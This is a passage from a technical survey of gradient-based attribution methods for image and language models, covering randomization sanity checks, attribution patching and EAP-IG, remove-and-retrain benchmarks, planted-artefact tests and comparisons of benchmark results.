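|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
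| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not reported |

These results agree with the 2018 results. The gradient and Grad-CAM change most, and integrated gradients keeps some of its structure when the signs of its values are dropped. The randomization was not quite complete because the normalization layers and part of the transformer's attention kept their trained values.

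The same experiment included LIME, which perturbs whole segments of the image instead of using gradients. On VGG-16 its HOG correlation was 0.86, although its rank correlation was only 0.26. LIME gives each segment a single value, and the segment borders come from the image, so they appear in the map whatever the network does.

### What a pass and a fail establish

If a map barely changes when all of the network's weights are randomized, a viewer can't use the map as displayed to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on that kind of image. The map is then no evidence of what the network learned, so it is unsuitable for finding faults in the model.

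Failing the test doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights everywhere, as the espresso and baboon images show, or that the underlying calculation is unchanged. *Playing the Network Backward* also compared the routes that the backward calculation takes through the network. For the two methods it examined, these routes differed about as much between a trained and a random network as between two random ones, even where the maps kept some of their structure. The information was lost when the methods reduced the calculation to one number per pixel. The test is therefore worth repeating with signs kept, without multiplying by the input and with a second similarity measure before a method is rejected.

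Passing both tests shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass without explaining the network's predictions. The input gradient also passes, but in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment it highlighted a pattern of lines that had almost no effect on the network's predictions.

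## Gradient attribution in transformers and language models

A gradient measures how a model's output responds to very small changes in its input, but a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long vector for each one, called the token's embedding. Everything after this step is differentiable, so gradient methods treat the embeddings as the input.

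### Attributing a prediction to tokens

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the usual form of gradient times input for a token t:

(z_t − z′_t) · ∇M,

where z_t is the token's embedding, z′_t is the embedding at the same place in the baseline, and ∇M is the gradient of the score M with respect to z_t. The dot means that one multiplies the two vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products. A single dimension of an embedding has no fixed meaning, so only the sum is worth reporting. Integrated gradients uses the same sum with the average gradient along the path.

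Suppose a token's embedding is (0.5, −1, 2) and the gradient there is (2, 1, 0.5). Each component of the gradient is multiplied by the difference between the embedding and a baseline, and the products are added to give the token's score. With a baseline of zeros, the products are 1, −1 and 1, so the score is 1. With a baseline of (0.5, 0, 1), they are 0, −1 and 0.5, so the score is −0.5. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by a difference, so people usually report its length, here about 2.3, which has no sign.

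The common baselines are a vector of zeros and the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. Neither clearly represents the absence of a word, because the zero vector is not normally any token's embedding and models learn to ignore padding.

Another text can also serve as the baseline. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", so the question becomes why the model continues the first with "are" and the second with "is". Every word except "keys" gets an attribution of zero because its embedding is the same in both sentences. The points between the two sentences still don't correspond to any text, since no word lies halfway between "key" and "keys", so the model has to process vectors that never occurred in training.

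### Which score to differentiate

A language model generates text one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and choosing one. To explain a chosen token, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) differentiates its log-probability. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models, uses the difference between two tokens' scores. Both choices cancel any arbitrary function added equally to every token's score, which would remain in a single score.

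For a whole answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ and a prompt x, the log-probability is a sum:

log P(answer) = Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

The gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients for each token. A prompt word that adds 2 to one token's log-probability and takes 2 from another's gets a total score of zero. Tokens to which the model gave a high probability also add little to the sum, because the gradient of a log-probability, like that of a probability, shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Each term also holds the earlier tokens of the answer fixed, so the sum can't show how a different prompt would have changed the text the model generated.

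Most of the recent evidence concerns single tokens or class labels. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested token attributions on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They measured how far the prediction fell without the highest-ranked tokens and how well it was preserved with only those tokens. Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), did better than the existing gradient methods.

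GIM is meant to correct a fault in how gradients pass through attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. At each position, the model computes an attention score for every token that position can attend to, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Lowering the first token's score shifts weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero for both scores, even though lowering both together would change the output.

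Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes gradients vanish. If s_j is the weight of token j and g_j is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to its attention score is

s_j Σₖ sₖ (g_j − gₖ),

which is close to zero when all the tokens with substantial weights have the same g. GIM recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with a higher temperature, which spreads the weights out. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the derivative for the first score becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08. The result is no longer the model's gradient, but an estimate of what happens when several scores change at once. Tests that remove many tokens together favour such a method.

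### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. Many models add a class token, and the classifier uses only that token's final vector.

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and Eshghi and colleagues explain that tokens take their place in transformers. The first number in every patch token's vector, arranged in the 14 by 14 grid of patches, makes one feature map, the second number makes another, and so on. The averaging and adding then work as before. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the score and their gradients are zero, so one has to use patch tokens from before the last attention operation. Attention can also carry information between any two patches, so a token's position is a weaker guide to where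 its content came from than a cell's position in a convolutional network.

Attention weights alone don't show which parts of an image support a particular class. Attention Rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the class token. It doesn't use the class being explained, so "cat" and "dog" get the same map for a given image. The weights also don't show how later layers use the information. For example, if the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.7 and patch B a weight of 0.1, and the derivatives of the cat score with respect to these weights are 0 and 4, then multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0 for A and 0.4 for B. B gets all of the attribution, although A gets seven times as much attention.

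Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, use this product, which is gradient times input applied to attention weights. They set negative values to zero, give more influence to attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) with larger gradients, and add up the later layers. (Their formula uses the gradient of the loss, which taken literally would keep the attention that counts against the class. Elsewhere they describe the gradient of the class score, which makes more sense.)

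FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of six methods on all five image datasets. This measure correlates the attributions of groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. But FocusViT's scores ranged only from 0.034 to 0.156, against 0 to 0.029 for Grad-CAM. Even the highest score means the attributions account for only about 2% of the variation in output change. Ali and colleagues also chose which layers to skip by maximising a faithfulness score on validation images, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

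LeGrad (Bousselham et al., 2024) uses the derivative with respect to the attention weights without multiplying it by the weights. It keeps the positive derivatives and combines them over heads and layers. In the example above, A would get 0 and B would get 4, because LeGrad measures sensitivity to attention rather than contribution.

### Seven methods on CLIP

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It has no fixed classes, so the score to explain is the similarity between an image's vector and the vector of a prompt such as "snake". This similarity has a gradient like any other score.

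In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) compared seven methods on paintings. The nearly 2,000 images came from two datasets, IconArt and ArtDL, with boxes marked around figures and objects in 10 and 59 classes. Schneider turned the maps into boxes as in the ImageNet test of Grad-CAM, but used the best threshold for each method. The table gives the percentage of boxes whose overlap with the marked box was at least 0.3 or 0.5, measured as shared area divided by combined area.

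| Method | IconArt, 0.3 | IconArt, 0.5 | ArtDL, 0.3 | ArtDL, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8 | 14.8 | 52.3 | 30.2 |
| LeGrad | 27.2 | 13.7 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Score-CAM | 24.1 | 10.4 | 35.6 | 16.7 |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4 | 11.2 | 38.2 | 17.3 |
| LayerCAM | 17.8 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8 | 5.8 | 24.2 | 11.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 7.0 |

CLIP Surgery changes the forward pass and uses no gradients. gScoreCAM is a faster version of Score-CAM that tests about 300 feature maps instead of all 3,072.

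Schneider also asked 33 people to mark the region that belonged to each of 14 prompts in seven artworks, then rank the seven maps by how well they matched. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Score-CAM ranked highest, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked lowest. Participants agreed closely about "flower" but hardly at all about "lustful".

LeGrad uses gradients and came second, so the results don't show that gradients fail on CLIP. However, LeGrad ran on a vision transformer while the other six methods ran on a convolutional ResNet, so part of its lead over Grad-CAM may come from the network. Grad-CAM did worst on large objects. On ArtDL, at the 0.3 threshold, it succeeded for 39% of medium-sized objects and 28% of large ones, while LeGrad's success rate rose from 43% to 70%. Grad-CAM may highlight only part of a large figure, which would be a poor basis for a box but could still be faithful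 to the model.

### From inputs to internal units

Researchers who study how language models work often want to attribute a prediction to parts of the model, such as its attention heads or its MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary units between attention layers). The reference method, activation patching, runs the model on a prompt, replaces one part's activation with its activation from a contrasting prompt, and measures how the output changes.

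A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompt changes the names, and the measure is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Each replacement takes a forward pass, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between parts in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

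Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. Let a be the activation on the original prompt, a* its replacement and M the output measure. A Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a*) = M(a) + (a* − a) · ∇M(a) + ½ (a* − a)ᵀ H (a* − a) + …,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the gradient leaves

M(a*) − M(a) ≈ (a* − a) · ∇M(a).

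Two forward passes give a and a* for every part of the model, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with a* as the baseline, so it fails under saturation as gradient times input does.

Integrated gradients repairs it by averaging the gradient along the segment from a to a*. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions of the activation's entries add up to the exact effect. Take M(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) again, and average the gradient over the midpoints of four equal steps:

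| Replacement | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 0 | −1 | −2 × 0 = 0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |
| 0 by 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

For the same curve, the gradient estimate misses the effect in one direction and doubles it in the other. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) traced one such overestimate in a real model to a curve that flattens towards the replacement, and found that the estimates were typically about twice the exact effects.

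### EAP-IG

Integrating separately for each part of the model loses most of attribution patching's speed. Hanna and colleagues developed a faster method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which scores the connections between parts, or edges. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and record the gradients at all edges. An edge's score is its change in activation times its average gradient. They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as attribution patching, regardless of the number of edges.

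EAP-IG moves the whole network along the path, whereas activation patching replaces one part's activation and leaves the others alone, so EAP-IG scores can differ from the exact effects of patching. Suppose two parts each output the input x, and M is the product of their outputs. If x is 1 in the original prompt and 0 in the other, patching the first part changes M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Attribution patching estimates this effect exactly, because the gradient of M with respect to the first part's output is the second part's output, which is 1 in the original prompt. Along the EAP-IG path, that gradient falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so the estimate is −0.5.

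This may be why Hanna and colleagues found mixed results. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with activation patching on every task, always higher than attribution patching scores did. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and attribution patching ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG was better at picking the top 50 or so edges.

Those top edges matter because researchers use the scores to extract a circuit, a small set of parts that should reproduce the model's behaviour when everything outside it gets activations from the other prompt. For subject–verb agreement, circuits from attribution patching failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, while those from EAP-IG worked with fewer. For IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those chosen by exact patching passed 80%.

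EAP-IG can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions, a measure that works for any task. When nothing has been patched, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the comparison on four tasks and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, averaged over many circuit sizes. EAP-IG beat attribution patching in all eleven combinations of model and task that they tested. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that both methods still need a contrasting prompt that lines up with the original.

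### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang compared estimates for individual parts with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest exact effects, they divided the average error by the range of exact effects. This relative error was between 7% and 69% for attribution patching. The table includes their correction, which adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps. The integrated gradients column uses ten steps and a separate path for each attention head.

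| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

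For M = 2a − a², changing a from 1 to 0 changes M by −1. The gradient at 1 is zero, but the second-order correction is ½ × (−2) × 1² = −1, which matches the actual effect. On the flat part of a ReLU network, the second derivative is also zero, so the correction does nothing. It can also overshoot when the replacement is far from the original, as with Pythia on IOI. The correction is faster than integrated gradients with a path per head, which would have taken about 25 days on one GPU for each task on the 8-billion-parameter model.

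In the rows for recalling facts, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction agree to within half a percentage point, yet both miss the exact effect by 40% or more. This is odd because both methods approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, so with too few steps one would expect them to be wrong in different ways. Integrated gradients also still had an error of 18.8% at about 40 steps on Pythia's IOI task. One possible explanation is that the exact measurement and the gradients describe slightly different interventions, in which case part of the error in these rows doesn't come from the approximation.

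Zhang and Wang also flag unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. Flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

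Gradient attribution can also miss tokens with attention weights near zero. At a weight of 0.01, the softmax has a slope of only about 0.01, so the token receives very little gradient. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), such a weight α becomes large once the attention score has increased by about log(1/α). For α = 0.01, an increase of 4.6 brings the weight to about a half.

Attribution patching can closely match exact effects on one model but not on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and written instructions. For π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. Of all the changes to the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changing the direction, but the exact effect was negative.

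The errors have some regularity. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four parts of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in one example, and that errors within a prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a few effects exactly, take the median error of a representative sample, and add it to the estimates they didn't check. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on IOI.

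### Relevance-style backward rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference a* − a but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In a transformer, most of their rules treat part of each operation as a constant during the backward pass:

- In a normalization layer, the number that the layer divides by is constant.
- In attention, the weights are constant.
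- In an activation function such as SiLU, which multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1, the factor is constant.
- In a product of two signals, each signal gets half the credit.

Euler's theorem explains why this helps, at least for a baseline of zero. Doubling the input of a normalization layer leaves its output unchanged, so k is 0 and gradient times input sums to zero. For a product of two signals, k is 2. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention layer multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results, 12 and 15, to get 180. The gradient is 120, so gradient times input is 360, twice the output. The rules bring k back to 1 in both cases. They also help with saturation. SiLU's slope is zero at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28. RelP instead uses the output divided by the input, which is 0.22.

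On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP sometimes matched exact patching much more closely than attribution patching did. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with exact patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. In a test on Pythia-70M, circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, though RelP needs only one backward pass.

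RelP, like some other variants of LRP, lacks implementation invariance, and it needs rules chosen for each architecture. Treating attention weights as constant also discards any effect that comes from changing where the model attends. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing these weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole state, so the loss was small in that case.

GIM, which also freezes the normalization and halves the credit in products, is meant to estimate what happens when several parts change together, not to agree better with exact patching. Edin and colleagues report that it achieves the best results on the circuit benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, but Zhang and Wang found that in 12 of 13 cases it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads.

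EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to approximate activation patching, but they often disagree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied both to six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

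## Comparing the methods by ablation and planted ground truth

A map that passes the randomization tests can still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers either remove the highlighted pixels and measure the effect, or set up a case where they already know which pixels matter.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed step by step in order of attribution, highest first. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The area under each curve gives a single score for the map. A good map has a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because the probability rises early.

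Suppose the output is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where each letter is 1 if that pixel is present and 0 if it is missing. The correct order is a, b, c, and the worst is the reverse:

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.67 |
| c, b, a | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.33 |

The curves are harder to interpret when two pixels carry the same information. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 whenever at least one of two pixels is present. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so whichever pixel is removed first appears useless.

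A more general objection is that a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on such photographs reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and about five sixths of the fall came from the original network's unfamiliarity with them.

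### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), around this finding.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
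4. Repeat for other percentages, and for a random ranking of the pixels.

A lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), with five networks trained on each altered dataset.

The input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when 10% of the pixels were removed. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet images, accuracy was 66.8% for the gradient and 68.2% for integrated gradients, against 63.5% for random removal. Plain SmoothGrad was no better. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did better than random, lowering accuracy to 11.1% and 10.4%.

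Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which the new network is given only the highest-ranked pixels and high accuracy indicates a good attribution method. They considered this test less informative, but the two are informative when read together. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracy on intact photographs is 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed |
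|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Input gradient | 57.5 | 56.1 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.6 | 60.3 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 55.3 | 12.4 | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 55.0 | 9.2 | 74.2 | 15.7 |

A model can classify birds almost as well from SmoothGrad's top tenth of the pixels as from intact photographs, and the same is true of its bottom tenth. A random tenth gives far worse results than either. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking therefore hold useful pixels, probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed values. This put strongly negative pixels last, although the class score responds to them as strongly as to the positive ones. Removing the "top" 90% leaves these negative pixels in the image.

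Squaring the values before ranking moved the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation from slightly worse than random to slightly better, which supports this explanation. The well-known result that these methods are no better than guessing is therefore partly due to ranking by signed values. But with squaring alone, the methods still scored far below squared SmoothGrad.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two smaller studies did, on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% were gone, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients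 poorly. The 2021 paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps, and smoothing the maps of the paper's own method made its results similar to Grad-CAM's.

### What retraining measures

Like DiffROAR, ROAR trains a new network, which may use different features from the original. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature x₁ when x₂ would serve equally well. When x₁ is removed, the new model learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so a correct attribution fails the ROAR test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and test several removal percentages partly to detect it.

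The problem also appears in the artificial data used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 features. Four carry information about the label but are contaminated by noise, and the other twelve contain only that same noise. A linear model trained on these data uses the twelve to cancel the noise in the four, so the twelve are suppressor variables, like age in the blood pressure example. The original model quickly fails as the twelve are removed. A retrained model stays accurate until all twelve are gone, because it can cancel the noise using the four alone.

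The original model depended on the twelve, so in this case ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information but not which ones the model used. Hooker and colleagues take the retrained result as the right one and say that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a ranking that puts the twelve first.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares removing scattered random pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle. Neither method uses a network to choose which pixels to remove.

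| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle explains nothing, yet at 90% removal it scores as well as VarGrad does on Birdsnap. A network can largely fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole.

Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Other researchers designed ROAD, a variant of ROAR, because the outline of the removed area can reveal the class. Across methods, the smoothness of the map accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

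They argue that blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score after blurring does not mean a more informative map. For example, suppose the input is two random bits and the label equals the first. A perfect attribution method shows which bit a given model relies on. Replacing every map with one that always highlights the first bit reduces accuracy after removal to chance, the best possible ROAR score, although the maps no longer distinguish one model from another.

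The rectangle is stronger evidence than the blurred map, because blurring a real map adds no information but can suppress noise and so make the ranking more accurate. The rectangle also casts doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

### Planting a feature that the network must use

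Zhou and colleagues alter the training data instead of removing features. They randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then added an artefact only to the photographs with one of the two labels. The artefact was a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. A network whose accuracy is far above 50% must be using the area where the artefact can appear.

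The test is sound because its labels are random. An earlier dataset paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, on the assumption that the network would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on that dataset could classify well using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the artefact's area. GradientSHAP, another name for expected gradients, did best of the five methods. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image, and a random map would place 40% there. The input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, and no method came consistently close to 100%. The study did not test integrated gradients with a single baseline.

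The score is stricter than it looks because it sums absolute values over the whole image, so even faint noise outside the area lowers it. When 40% of the image receives 69% of the attribution, a pixel inside that area receives on average about 3.3 times as much as one outside, a difference a viewer might well notice.

Other results are stronger evidence against the methods. As a network learned to rely on the artefact during training, the share of attribution on it should have risen, but it rose clearly only for GradientSHAP with the watermark. The methods also did not reliably find faint artefacts, which are the ones people most need help finding. They often detected a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when it was absent, although its absence was all that led the network to choose the other label.

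Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before applying it to a model of interest, by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature.

### Networks built by hand

Planted data show that the network uses an area, but not which pixels in that area it uses. For example, in *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of the image, and a network reached 100% training accuracy using only those at the edge.

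They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Given an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, it counts the pixels of each patch colour and outputs the most common one. Every pixel of the target colour raises the probability of that class, every pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and all of them count equally, so the correct attribution is known for every pixel.

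The F₁ score combines precision (how much of the attribution lies on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). A method passes if it scores at least 0.5. Integrated gradients passes when its baseline is the exact background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each channel), but fails when the baseline is black (0 in each channel).

The difference comes mostly from precision. With the exact baseline, every background pixel equals its baseline value and so gets zero attribution, which makes much of the success automatic. With a black baseline, background pixels can receive attribution. On real photographs, no one can set the baseline to the exact colour of everything irrelevant.

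When Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer to match Grad-CAM's coarse grid, Grad-CAM passed for pixels that support the class. Its map highlighted the relevant pixels but spread beyond them, because enlarging the map blurs it. Grad-CAM cannot pass for pixels that count against the class, because it sets negative values to zero.

A hand-built network can also test the deletion and insertion curves themselves. Zhang and colleagues made a version with extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count, as a trained network might when pixels go missing. They ranked the attribution methods by their insertion and deletion scores and compared these rankings with the one from the known answer:

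| Response to unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation, insertion | Rank correlation, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Behaves erratically | 0.02 | 0.47 |

With the erratic network, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the ground truth. Neither ranking was reliable, even with the well-behaved network. The main weakness of this evidence is that no trained network closely resembles a colour counter, so the correlations may differ in size for trained networks.

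### The four methods side by side

The two 2026 benchmarks that compare the methods most directly cover different properties. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and the image network of CLIP. It used six metrics on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, and explained only correct predictions. One metric, sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution map when small disturbances are added to the image.

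In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measured how similar a map remains after more realistic changes to the image, such as rotating it by 15 degrees, brightening it or compressing it. They counted only cases where the predicted class stayed the same. Their similarity score averages SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest values.

The table also includes results from retraining and from known answers. The insertion, deletion and sensitivity scores come from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*.

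| Test | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ResNet-50 (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.320 | 0.564 | 0.630 |
| Insertion, ViT | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.525 |
| Insertion, CLIP | 0.173 | 0.298 | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| Deletion, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.165 |
| Deletion, ViT | 0.163 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| Deletion, CLIP | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.248 |
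| Sensitivity, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | 0.477 | 0.350 | 0.773 | 0.575 |
| Sensitivity, ViT | 0.336 | 0.256 | 0.897 | 0.400 |
| Sensitivity, CLIP | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.814 | 0.299 |
| Similarity after realistic changes, ImageNet (higher is better) | not tested | 0.457 | not tested | 0.722 |
| ROAR accuracy, Food-101, 90% removed (lower is better) | 78.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% | not tested |
| Share on a planted artefact (higher is better) | below 69% | not tested | below 69% | below 69% |
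| Hand-built network | not reported | passes with the exact baseline only | not reported | passes for supporting pixels |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. A compact patch probably lets the network recognise an object early as the pixels return, while the removal of scattered pixels disrupts the image more than the removal of a patch. The benchmark includes a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions, meant as a lower bound, and its deletion score of 0.082 was twice as good as Grad-CAM's. (Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspected the opposite bias in their brain scans, so the effect may depend on the images and on what replaces the missing pixels.)

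The ranking of the methods can also change with the architecture and the type of image. Grad-CAM has the worst deletion score of the four methods on ResNet-50 and CLIP but the best on the ViT. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank over the six metrics was 4.5 and the input gradient's was 9.5, where lower is better. On all three sets of CT scans, the input gradient did better, with average ranks of 4.5 to 6.2, against 7.3 to 8.5 for Grad-CAM.

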